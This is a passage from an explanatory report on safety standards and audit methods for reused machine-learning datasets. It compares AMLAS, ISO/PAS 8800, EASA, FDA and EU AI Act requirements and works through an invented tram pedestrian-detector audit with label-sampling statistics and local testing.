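AMLAS lets developers reuse existing data that suit the new context. They should record in the log why the data can transfer to the new domain and any assumptions about their relevance. For example, a team using American hospital records for a British system should describe how patients, policies and equipment differ between the countries, and how those differences affect the data. AMLAS requires the log and the validation, but this advice appears in notes and examples, which it treats as clarification.

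A team using the JAAD pedestrian dataset may have to justify its limited range of crossings, and what counts as a good justification depends on the task. Suppose a dataset mostly shows crossings without traffic lights, and the car will drive in a town where most crossings have them. The team could argue that a person looks much the same at both kinds of crossing, and check this on a sample of local images. That argument would be much weaker for a system that predicts whether someone is about to step into the road, because people waiting for a signal behave differently.

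Developers may also have to recheck the labels, even if the original team documented its labelling process. A box around a whole pedestrian can be correct for its original purpose but not mark the point nearest the road. Hawkins and colleagues suggest several kinds of evidence that labels are accurate, such as a rule that at least three people agree on each label, or an expert's review of a random sample.

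### Why a public benchmark cannot stay hidden

AMLAS requires a log of how the developers were kept from seeing the verification data. The separation should be stricter for more critical models. For example, the verification data might come from different hospitals, and a different team or organisation might verify the model.

A public benchmark cannot fully provide this separation, even if its publisher withholds the test labels, because developers can submit many models and keep the one with the best score. Suppose a team submits 20 classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, to a benchmark with 1,000 test images. The standard error of each score is about 0.95 percentage points. If the classifiers' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 91.8% on average, although it is no better than the others. Real classifiers often fail on the same images, which makes the effect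 smaller. Developers may also have trained on other recordings from the same streets, and they can design their model around what they know of the benchmark.

### Road vehicles

Two documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) cover this problem for road vehicles. ISO 21448 deals with systems that can be dangerous without any fault, for example because a working camera and detector cannot recognise a pedestrian in fog. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists an annex of ISO 21448 on the standard's implications for machine learning. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has a lower status than a full International Standard.

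Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 together with standards that apply to the whole vehicle. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, first analyses the vehicle using ISO 21448 and ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. This produces safety requirements for the detector, such as finding stop signs in 95% of frames, and ISO/PAS 8800 guides the work from there. If the detector meets a requirement in only part of its input space, its developers must report this to the team responsible for the vehicle. A team whose reused images contain no fog must therefore report the gap, and the vehicle team can respond by keeping the car out of fog.

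ISO/PAS 8800 has about 16 pages on data, out of 172. According to its ISO contents list, these pages cover the stages of a dataset's life from safety analysis and requirements through to maintenance. The specification distinguishes verification, which confirms that specified requirements have been met, from validation, which confirms that the requirements for a particular intended use have been met. A public dataset could pass verification against its publisher's specification but fail validation for a new vehicle.

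ISO marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and in October registered two parts of a planned International Standard to replace it, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will cover definitions, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts could cover specific methods such as machine learning.

Neither document is law, but ignoring them carries a legal risk. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that product laws typically require development in line with the state of the art, which can include standards and industry practice as well as research. A manufacturer that departs from a relevant standard may therefore need a convincing reason why the standard does not apply.

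### Aviation and guidance for all industries

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper. According to EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), a research report by outside contractors, the paper's second issue covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions under human oversight. Developers have to show that their data are complete and representative of the operational domain, and someone has to verify this independently. The concept paper is guidance, and the contractors' report does not bind EASA. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications for trustworthy AI.

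The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Data Safety Guidance* (2026) is the only one of these documents with a principle about reuse. The guidance, from a British professional network, covers all safety-related data, including railway signal layouts and nautical charts as well as training data. Its sixth principle requires developers to keep following the other principles whenever data are changed, reused or repurposed, because a new use can have different data requirements and need new evidence. For example, data that are recent enough for one purpose may be out of date for another.

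The guidance also requires developers to plan for missing and hidden data and assess their impact. It lists 24 properties that data may need, including traceability to a source and an audit trail of changes. The stroke dataset with a confidential source would fail both. Anyone claiming conformance must provide evidence for each item marked "shall", and must document and get approval for any departure from an item marked "should". If another applicable standard sets specific objectives for data, those normally take precedence.

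### Medical devices and the EU AI Act

In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published principles for machine learning in medical devices. Under these principles, data should represent the intended patients, and test data should be independent of the training data. In January 2025, the FDA issued draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, on what manufacturers should submit about their data, including how they collected the data, how they established the correct answers and how well the data represent the people who will use the device.

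FDA guidance does not bind manufacturers, who can use another approach if it satisfies the law. But many AI devices need the agency's clearance or approval before they go on sale, so a manufacturer with no record of where its data came from may struggle to convince the reviewers.

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets legal requirements for the data used in AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the place and setting in which the system will be used, as far as its purpose requires.

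Several of the Article's requirements matter especially for reused data. Providers must address where the data came from, how they were collected and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for bias and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. A provider that trained a medical device on a dataset of unknown origin would find these requirements very hard to meet.

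Article 10 of the EU AI Act does not apply directly to cars, trains or aircraft. The Act leaves these to the laws for each sector, and the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it makes new rules under those laws. Article 10 applies to medical devices from 2 August 2027 under the Act as adopted, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to as late as 2 August 2028.

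| Document | Field | Legally binding? | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Autonomous systems | No | Version 1, February 2021 |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles | No | Published June 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Road vehicles | No | Published December 2024, marked for revision February 2026 |
| EASA concept paper | Aviation | No | Issue 2, March 2024 |
| Data Safety Guidance | All industries | No, unless a contract or standard requires it | Version 4.0, February 2026 |
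| FDA guidance on AI devices | Medical devices in the US | No | Draft, January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | High-risk AI, including many medical devices | Yes, from its application date | In force August 2024, applies to medical devices from August 2027 as adopted |

### What driving datasets document

Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm examined how far widely used driving datasets provide the evidence that ISO/PAS 8800 calls for. They took nine properties from the specification and looked for evidence of each in the publications describing the datasets. They called the evidence explicit if it was clearly documented, and partial if it was present but not fully specified or measured.

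| Property | What counts as evidence | KITTI | nuScenes and Waymo Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labelling rules, quality checks or a measured error rate | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Coverage targets or checks for missing metadata | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Signs that the data match the real-world phenomenon | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | Rules for splitting the data and checks for leakage | Partial | None |
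| Integrity | Protection against corruption and processing errors | Explicit | Explicit |
| Representativeness | Analysis of bias relative to the ODD | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | Plans for ageing, drift and new versions | None | Partial |
| Traceability | Material for reconstructing how the data were used | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective and repeatable evaluation | Explicit | Explicit |

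Most of the properties with explicit evidence are ones researchers need to compare algorithms fairly. A safety engineer also needs to know which situations the dataset covers, how well it matches the operational design domain (ODD) and how many labels are wrong, but the evidence for these is partial at best.

Even explicit evidence shows only that the publishers documented something. KITTI has explicit evidence of correctness, yet its original labels missed an estimated 41.5% of objects, according to the re-annotation described earlier. A gap in the documents does not prove a fault either, but there is a known fault with independence. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study by Lilja and colleagues, who found that the training and test data in nuScenes and another dataset, Argoverse 2, often cover the same places. When they separated the data by location, the scores of models that draw road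 maps from sensor data dropped significantly.

Abbaspour and colleagues also turn the properties into requirements that a program can check. One requires at least 10,000 images for training and validation, all fully annotated, so a dataset of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated fails. Another requires that pedestrians be no more than 70% hidden.

These checks catch mistakes in processing, such as a batch of images that skipped annotation, but they are weak evidence of safety. A dataset in which every pedestrian is in full view would meet the 70% limit. A third example requires at least 2,200 frames of real test data, which could come from a single 73-second drive at 30 frames a second. Abbaspour and colleagues expect reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but do not show the difficult calculation this requires.

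### Should standards set numerical thresholds?

None of the documents in the comparison sets a general limit on the share of wrong labels or missing cases, so two assessors could disagree about whether the same dataset complies. Nolte and colleagues, some of whom work for vehicle makers and a railway operator, object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to trace safety from the whole vehicle down to the AI without giving them a specific method. They want methods more than numerical limits, but an assessor struggles to judge compliance without either.

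Where no limits are set, developers choose their own. Abbaspour and colleagues report that users of benchmark datasets typically aim to beat a baseline, match leaderboard results or reach a target set by their own project. If the baseline was dangerous, a detector that beats it may still be unsafe.

The argument against universal thresholds is that an acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error can cause and on the other safeguards in place. Under AMLAS, developers can base acceptable risk on an existing system, existing standards or the views of experts and users, and a second sensor may reduce the performance required of the model. ISO/PAS 8800 takes a similar approach, starting from the vehicle's safety requirements, and includes guidance on designing thresholds.

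Applying a threshold also requires a way to measure completeness and representativeness. EASA's contractors identified more than 15 factors that influence these properties, and tested methods on tasks such as transcribing air traffic control communications and finding damage on aircraft. None of the methods could isolate even some of the factors, and all the methods needed expert analysis. A rule requiring 95% coverage would also reward developers for choosing an easy list of conditions. The highD dataset, for example, got a perfect score on a list with no weather categories.

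Hessami and Sutherland (2020), in *Safety Critical Integrity Assurance in Large Datasets*, doubt that compliance is the right goal. Engineers used to prove safety-critical data correct by checking them before use, which was feasible because the datasets were fairly small. Hessami and Sutherland argue that this strategy does not deal adequately with the errors that lead to accidents and becomes increasingly useless as datasets grow.

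Developers can still derive a number for a particular system. Suppose a detector may miss at most 5% of pedestrians, and misses 2% of those with labels in a test set. Let u be the share of pedestrians without labels. In the worst case, the detector misses all of them, so it certainly meets the requirement only if

(1 − u) × 2% + u ≤ 5%

u ≤ 3.1%

Even the improved Cityscapes labels miss an estimated 3.8% of objects, although not all of these are pedestrians. If the detector were allowed to miss only 0.1% of pedestrians, and missed 0.05% of the labelled ones, u would have to be below about 0.05%, or one pedestrian in 2,000. A single limit for both systems would be far too loose for the second or needlessly strict for the first.

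## How should a safety engineer audit a dataset before relying on it?

An audit has to start from the system that will use the data, because acceptable shares of wrong labels and missing cases differ between systems. The sequence below puts cheap checks first, so that a dataset of unknown origin fails before anyone pays for new labels or recordings. Each step has a rule for when to move on or abandon the dataset.

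| Step | Input | Check | Evidence produced | Stopping rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Write data requirements | Safety requirements, operational domain, sensor design | Whether someone else could test each requirement | Dated specification and test plan | Leave the dataset unopened until every requirement has a test |
| 2. Establish provenance, version and licence | Files, documentation, licence | Who recorded what, where, when and how, and which uses the licence permits | Provenance record and checksum | Reject if the origin is unknown or the licence forbids the use |
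| 3. Search for duplicates and shared ancestry | Files, plus all other data and pretrained models in the project | Copies, near copies and common sources | List of duplicates and a family tree of the data | Continue once no test sample has a copy in the training data |
| 4. Compare coverage | Requirements, metadata, maps, weather records | Number of separate recordings in each slice | List of gaps | Continue once every critical gap has a planned remedy |
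| 5. Compare frequencies and look for shortcuts | Labels, metadata, estimates from operation | Differences from operation, and features that give away the label | Table of differences and shortcut tests | Continue once each difference has a correction or a written reason |
| 6. Sample the labels | Random sample and labelling rules | A fresh search by independent reviewers | Error count and upper limit on the error rate | Pass or fail at the sample size and error count chosen in advance |
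| 7. Test on local data | Trained model and recordings its developers have not seen | Misses in each slice | Pass, fail or undetermined for each slice | Stop once every slice passes or has another safeguard |
| 8. Record the decision | All the evidence so far | Whether it supports the stated use | Signed decision with conditions for reopening it | Reopen when any condition occurs |

An invented example shows how the steps work. A tram operator wants a camera system that warns the driver, and brakes if necessary, when someone is on or near the track. Public tram data are scarce, so the team building the pedestrian detector hopes to use CarStreets, an imaginary public dataset of 80,000 labelled images from 800 car drives of 20 seconds each, recorded in three cities.

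### Write the requirements before opening the dataset

A tram cannot steer around anyone, so the detector has to find people early enough for the tram to stop. At speed v, with reaction time t and deceleration a, the stopping distance is

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

A tram travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), with a reaction time of one second and a deceleration of 2 m/s², needs 13.9 + 48.2, or about 62 metres, to stop. The team adds a small margin and requires detection at 65 metres. With a camera like KITTI's, a person 1.75 metres tall is about 19 pixels high at that distance. The first data requirement is therefore a label on every person at least 19 pixels high.

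Other dataset requirements come from the route. Kroth and colleagues cite a German study that grades tram operation by how much a tram interacts with other road users. Operation is simple on a separate track bed, complex on a shared street and highly complex in a busy pedestrian zone. They divide each setting into day and night, which gives six slices, and require at least 50 separate recordings of each slice.

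A team that looks at the data first may be tempted to define the operational domain by what it finds there. Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) identified this as one of the difficulties in specifying data after interviewing ten practitioners for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. Six of the ten described missing requirements on variety or criteria for completeness. One had been told to collect data in varying weather and did not know what that meant.

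In *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020) worked through an early railway case, a system that reads light signals from a moving train. They propose three documents: a definition standard with about 50 general recommendations, a requirement specification that applies them to the particular dataset, and a verification plan with a test for each requirement. Three experts contribute, one on train operation, one on cameras and recording, and one on machine learning.

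Picard and colleagues look for conditions that could affect the signal reader by following the light from its source to the sensor and asking what could change the image. Their list includes rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the picture. They also warn that a learned model may be sensitive to conditions that hardly affect a human driver. For the pedestrian detector, the same method would add raindrops on the tram's windscreen and reflections of the cab lights at night.

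One of the tests Picard and colleagues describe calculates the sun's elevation from the time and GPS position of each image. The dataset fails if the share of images in any band of elevations differs from the specification by more than 10%. Because the test needs times and positions, they want the verification plan written before anyone records data. A team reusing data may find that nobody kept the times and positions, and Picard and colleagues call the use of off-the-shelf data bad practice. They describe a process but report no results for a finished dataset, so their case does not show how much the process improves a signal reader.

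### Establish provenance, version and licence

The tram team downloads CarStreets, notes its version and checksum, and reads the licence, which allows commercial use. If it allowed only research, the team would end the audit here.

Most of the remaining evidence for this step comes from the publisher's documentation. Gebru and colleagues proposed a well-known format for this documentation, Datasheets for Datasets. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists the format's questions, which include who made the dataset and why, whether it has known errors or redundancies, and which tasks people should not use it for.

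A good datasheet can reveal exclusions, missing data and changes in equipment. *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation* (Ong, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) documents 4.9 million eye images from 85,444 patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The dataset excludes children and anyone who did not have a suitable scan at their first visit, which may leave out people who cannot hold the position for a scan. Ethnicity is missing for 47.4% of patients, and the hospital largely switched from one manufacturer's scanners to another's during the period covered.

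The datasheet also shows that only 25.2% of patients have a coded diagnosis of macular disease, which affects the centre of the retina. The other patients may be healthy, or a doctor may have recorded the diagnosis only in a letter. A developer who treated them all as healthy would create false labels.

Many datasets come with incomplete documentation. *CroissantMiner* (2026) checked 602 papers describing datasets for 30 items of information and found 64% of the items on average. More than 90% of the papers covered intended uses and limitations, but fewer than 25% gave the collection period or described missing data. Without the collection period, an engineer cannot tell whether a street dataset predates electric scooters.

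A complete datasheet cannot prove that the labels are right. Ong and colleagues recommend that experts grade a representative sample of their images to measure label accuracy. Documentation of a whole collection can also hide one bad part. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes XTREMESPEECH, a language dataset from four countries with otherwise exemplary documentation. The Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13, not far above chance agreement.

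*From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) explores datasheets as a source of requirements but notes that such documents are often inconsistent and incomplete. A datasheet for reused data cannot replace the team's own requirements, because its publisher describes the dataset's contents without knowing anything about the tram.

The CarStreets datasheet lists the cities, dates and camera positions, so the audit can continue. According to the datasheet, annotators skipped anyone less than 25 pixels tall. With this camera, that excludes most people more than about 50 metres away, so the labels cannot meet the 65-metre requirement without repair.

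### Search for duplicates and shared ancestry

The search for duplicate images covers everything the project uses, including other datasets and pretrained models. Checksums find identical files but miss copies that someone has resized or compressed. To find those, software can shrink each image to an 8 × 8 grid of grey squares and record whether each square is lighter or darker than the average, which gives a 64-digit binary code. Near copies have almost the same code, so a person can then compare the images whose codes are closest.

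The tram team had planned to test its detector on a second public dataset with 400 drives. The codes match images from 120 of these drives to CarStreets, and a closer look at the documentation shows that the second dataset drew on CarStreets. The team removes the 120 drives from the test set. It also learns that the supplier of its pretrained model cannot list the training data. The model may therefore have seen any public image, so the team has no public test set that it can trust to be new to the model.

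Picard and colleagues also warn of leakage between neighbouring video frames, so the tram team keeps each drive whole and puts all drives along the same street into the same data split.

### Compare coverage with the operational domain

CarStreets includes GPS positions, so the team can place its 800 drives on a map. Forty-six follow a street with tram rails, which gives 43 recordings for the daytime street slice and three for the night-time one. None follows a separate track bed or enters a pedestrian zone, so the other four slices are empty. No slice reaches the required 50 recordings.

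The dataset can still be useful for training, because people on ordinary streets look much like people near a tram. The team lists each gap with a remedy, in most cases new recordings from the tram's own camera, which sits higher than the cameras on the cars.

A dataset can have a high coverage score and still lack some weather conditions, as highD did. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, checked RailSem19, a railway dataset made from internet videos, and found 712 of 714 possible combinations of two labels. The weather labels covered sun, rain and cloud but not fog. They then tested a model that marks out the track and its surroundings. When they added artificial fog to the test images, the average overlap between predicted and correct regions fell from 57.68% to 43.87%. Real fog could have a larger or smaller effect.

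*Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) suggests making a list of conditions more complete by drawing it from an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in a field. The paper uses one ontology for emergency vehicles and another for image-quality problems such as motion blur.

### Compare frequencies and look for shortcuts

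The tram operator's timetable shows that 35% of its service runs after dark, but only 10% of the images in CarStreets were taken at night. The team reweights the night images when it calculates average errors and over-samples night recordings in training. Picard and colleagues allow such deliberate differences between the data and operating conditions if the developers justify them.

The team then looks for shortcuts, using a method such as G-AUDIT for the recorded attributes and its own knowledge for those not recorded. It notices that 96% of the people directly in front of the car are on marked crossings, because drivers rarely meet pedestrians in the road elsewhere. A detector trained on these images could learn to treat the white stripes as evidence of a person. It could then miss people in the streets and pedestrian zones where trams run, where many people are on the track and there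 are few stripes.

To test whether a detector relies on crossing stripes to detect people, the team edits the stripes out of images with people on crossings. If the miss rate rises from 2% to 6%, the detector relies partly on the stripes. To check that the editing itself is not responsible, the team makes a similar edit elsewhere in the image, such as removing a shop sign. The team then adds images of people standing on rails away from crossings, retrains the detector and repeats the test.

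### Sample the labels

Nobody can carefully check 80,000 images, so the team checks a random sample. The earlier calculation for situations that never appear in a dataset also works for errors that never appear in a sample. If 1% of the images contain at least one labelling error, the probability of finding none falls below 5% at 299 images:

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

If reviewers find no errors in 299 randomly chosen images, the team can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the images contain one. If it wants to allow for some errors, it needs a larger sample. For c allowed errors, the required size is the smallest n for which

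P(at most c errors in n images) ≤ 5%

when the true error rate equals the limit.

| Errors found | Images needed to support a rate below 1% | Images needed to support a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 3 | 773 | 7,752 |

The team has to choose a row before it starts checking. Suppose it plans to check 299 images, finds one error, then checks another 174 and finds no more. The total of one error in 473 images matches a row, but the team cannot claim that row's full confidence, because it would also have accepted the labels if the first 299 had been clean. A dataset with a true error rate of 1% would pass this procedure about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

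*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends acceptance sampling, a method from manufacturing that passes or fails a batch without estimating its exact error rate. The paper reports that this can take up to 50% fewer checks than estimating the error rate with a confidence interval. Acceptance sampling includes two-stage plans, which allow a second round of checks.

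An acceptance test can reject good labels as well as pass bad ones. A dataset with errors in 0.5% of its images meets a 1% limit but has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-image test. With 773 images and three allowed errors, its chance rises to 46%. At a true error rate of 0.1%, the chance of passing is 74% with the smaller sample and 99% with the larger one. A team that expects a few errors may therefore save money by paying for the larger sample at the start.

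Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole images instead of single boxes, because errors within an image are often related. They recommend choosing the images at random, since a sample of images that software has flagged as suspicious would give a biased estimate of the error rate.

The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 80% of the faulty images, a clean sample of 299 supports only the claim that the error rate is below 1.25%, and the team needs 373 clean images to support the 1% claim. The team can estimate what share of faulty images the reviewers notice by adding images with known errors to the sample.

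A claim about the whole dataset is also weak evidence about its slices. If 10% of the images in CarStreets were taken at night, a random sample of 299 includes about 30 night images. Finding no errors in those 30 rules out only error rates above 9.5%. To make separate claims for day and night in each of the three cities, the team needs 6 × 299 = 1,794 images. To be 95% confident in all six claims at once, the team can divide the 5% risk by six, which raises the sample to 477 per slice, or 2,862 in total.

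The tram team plans to check 299 images and accept the labels only if it finds no errors. It counts only people at least 25 pixels tall, because it already knows that smaller ones have no labels. Reviewers who have not seen the original labels find errors in nine images, or 3.0%, so the labels fail. The true rate could be as high as 5.2%. Seven of the nine errors involve people partly hidden by parked cars, so a detector trained on these labels might learn to ignore someone stepping out from behind a parked car.

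### Test on independently collected local data

The team needs to test a detector trained on CarStreets on new recordings from the tram's own camera, because inspecting the dataset cannot establish whether the detector will work from the front of a tram. The team keeps these recordings from the developers and has them labelled by people who have not seen the detector's answers. It counts each encounter with a person once, however many frames it fills, and counts it as missed if the detector has not found the person by the time the tram needs to start braking. The detector may miss at most 1% of encounters.

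Counting frames as if they were independent can make the evidence look far stronger than it is. In *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, Patel and Jung (2026) tested whether a setting that limits false detections by laser-based car detectors in one condition, such as clear weather, still does so in another, such as rain. When they counted frames, 168 of 240 tests gave a definite result. When they counted whole recordings, which is necessary because frames within a recording are similar, only five did.

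The table shows the tram team's results. For each slice, the team chose in advance how many encounters to test and how many misses to allow, using the same calculation it had used for the labels.

| Slice | Encounters | Misses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate track, day | 299 | 0 | Pass |
| Separate track, night | 40 | 0 | Undetermined, since the miss rate could be as high as 7.2% |
| Shared street, day | 628 | 2 | Pass |
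| Shared street, night | 299 | 0 | Pass |
| Pedestrian zone, day | 299 | 13 | Fail |
| Pedestrian zone, night | 299 | 21 | Fail |

Each pass holds with 95% confidence on its own. If a safety case depends on all three, the combined confidence is at least 85%, so a team that wants higher confidence would use larger samples.

People rarely walk on the separate track at night, so the team recorded only 40 encounters there. The team could stage more encounters with actors on a closed section, as the RailGoerl24 team did, but 259 staged encounters with ten actors would not be 259 independent tests.

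Random samples are good for estimating how often a detector fails, but reviewers may have to check many frames to find out how it fails. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes a protocol, RISC, that directs part of the review towards dangerous conditions. It gives each of these conditions, called risk slices, a weight based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is, and how far good average results might lead people to trust the system too much. A frame's risk score is the sum of the weights of its slices, and reviewers check the frames with the highest scores.

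Hüger tried this on 1,000 front-camera frames from the Zenseact Open Dataset, a public driving collection, with a limit of 200 frames for review. A language model suggested slices and he chose six, including people close to vehicles (weight 0.23), night (0.19) and small or distant people (0.15). A frame with a small pedestrian beside a car would score 0.23 + 0.15 = 0.38. He counted a frame as a critical failure if it belonged to at least one risk slice and the detector missed at least one pedestrian in it. Critical failures made up 34.0% of a random selection, 35.0% of a selection by simple rules and 98.5% of the RISC selection.

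The size of this increase depends heavily on the definition of a critical failure, which counts only frames in a risk slice. Only 366 of the 1,000 frames were in one, so a random selection could be expected to contain at most about 37% critical failures, even if the detector failed in every frame. The random selection came close to that maximum because the detector, a small general-purpose model, missed 95.5% of the pedestrians in those frames. Most of the increase therefore comes from choosing frames that were in a risk slice. With a better detector, the comparison would show more clearly whether high risk scores predict failures.

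RISC also cannot find conditions that the pool lacks. The 1,000 frames included two at night and three with glare, and the final 200 included both night frames and none with glare. Several tags came from the detector Hüger was testing, so if it detected nobody in a frame, it could not tag that frame as containing a small pedestrian or a crowd. Hüger presents the figures as a measure of how productive the review was, not of how safe the detector is, and recommends stating which slices remain poorly covered.

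The tram team uses the method on a separate set of local recordings and gives a high weight to people who emerge from behind a stopped tram. The team finds that the detector often misses people in dense groups, which may explain the failures in the pedestrian zone. It adds these frames to the training data but keeps the random test encounters hidden from the developers.

### Decide what the evidence supports

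The team can now choose among six decisions, and it can combine several of them.

| Decision | Evidence that justifies it |
|---|---|
| Accept | Known origin and lawful use, all data requirements met in every slice, and test data that the developers have not seen |
| Accept for training only | Known origin and lawful use, no unrepaired fault likely to teach dangerous behaviour, and a model that passes on separate local data |
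| Repair | Faults that the team can locate and correct, followed by a pass on a fresh sample |
| Restrict the operational domain | Failures or missing evidence confined to conditions the operator can reliably exclude, with passes in all remaining slices |
| Add run-time monitoring | Tests showing that the monitor catches dangerous inputs in time, and a safe response when it does |
| Reject | Unknown origin, a forbidden use, or faults that would cost more to repair than new data would cost to collect |

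Full acceptance is rarely possible for a public dataset, because developers can usually see the test data. The tram team accepts CarStreets for training only, on condition that it repairs the labels. Re-annotating all 80,000 images at the 11 minutes per image reported earlier would take nearly 15,000 hours. Since neighbouring frames are so similar, the team keeps one image per second, which leaves 16,000 images and about 2,900 hours. Searching only for people should take less time. After the repair, the team draws a new sample of 299 images, because the annotators may have corrected the first sample with particular care. The results in the table of encounters come from the detector trained on the repaired data.

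The team also removes pedestrian zones, and the separate track at night, from the operational domain. The system switches off there and clearly tells the driver, and the tram runs as it did before. This restriction is easy to enforce because a tram follows a fixed route and its position is known. A restriction based on rain would be weaker because the system would first have to recognise the rain. Patel and Jung point out that errors in recognising rain have to count towards the permitted error rate.

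A run-time monitor checks the camera images while the tram is moving and flags those on which the detector may be unreliable. Suppose dirt on the windscreen affects 2% of encounters and makes the detector miss 30% of them. This adds 0.6 percentage points to the overall miss rate, more than half of the permitted 1%. A monitor that catches 90% of these cases in time cuts this to 0.06 points. But if it checks the image once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of checks, the driver will get 3.6 false alarms an hour and may start to ignore the alarms.

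Sahu and Carlan tested a monitor on a stop-sign detector. Artificial snow had raised the share of signs the detector missed from 3.33% to 32.6%. Among the snowy images that the monitor let through, the detector missed 7.9%. This figure means little without the share of images that the monitor rejects, because a monitor that rejects nearly everything also lets few misses through. Patel and Jung found this problem in their tests, where a setting chosen in one condition kept false detections below 1% in another only by discarding at least 71% of the correct detections. A pedestrian detector that discarded so many correct detections would be useless unless the tram stopped or slowed whenever it discarded a detection.

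Several practitioners interviewed by Heyn and colleagues had practical objections to monitors. Vehicle computers have little spare capacity, and a monitor can delay the system or reduce the number of correct detections. One interviewee argued that safety should come from the model and the monitor together, not from the monitor alone. The tram team follows this principle by using a monitor for dirt and glare in the slices that passed, without relying on one to make the pedestrian zone safe.

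The decision record lists the CarStreets version, the permitted use, the evidence for each slice and the person who approved it. It also lists the events that would reopen the decision: a new version or withdrawal of the dataset, a different camera or windscreen, an extension of the line, any failure to detect a person in service, or a lasting rise in the monitor's alarm rate. If the operator later wants to use the system in pedestrian zones, the team returns to the first step with new requirements.

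As with the stroke and diabetes datasets, an engineer can reject a dataset without proving that its data are false. If the publisher of CarStreets had refused to say where it got the images, the team would have been right to stop at the second step, even if the detector had scored well.
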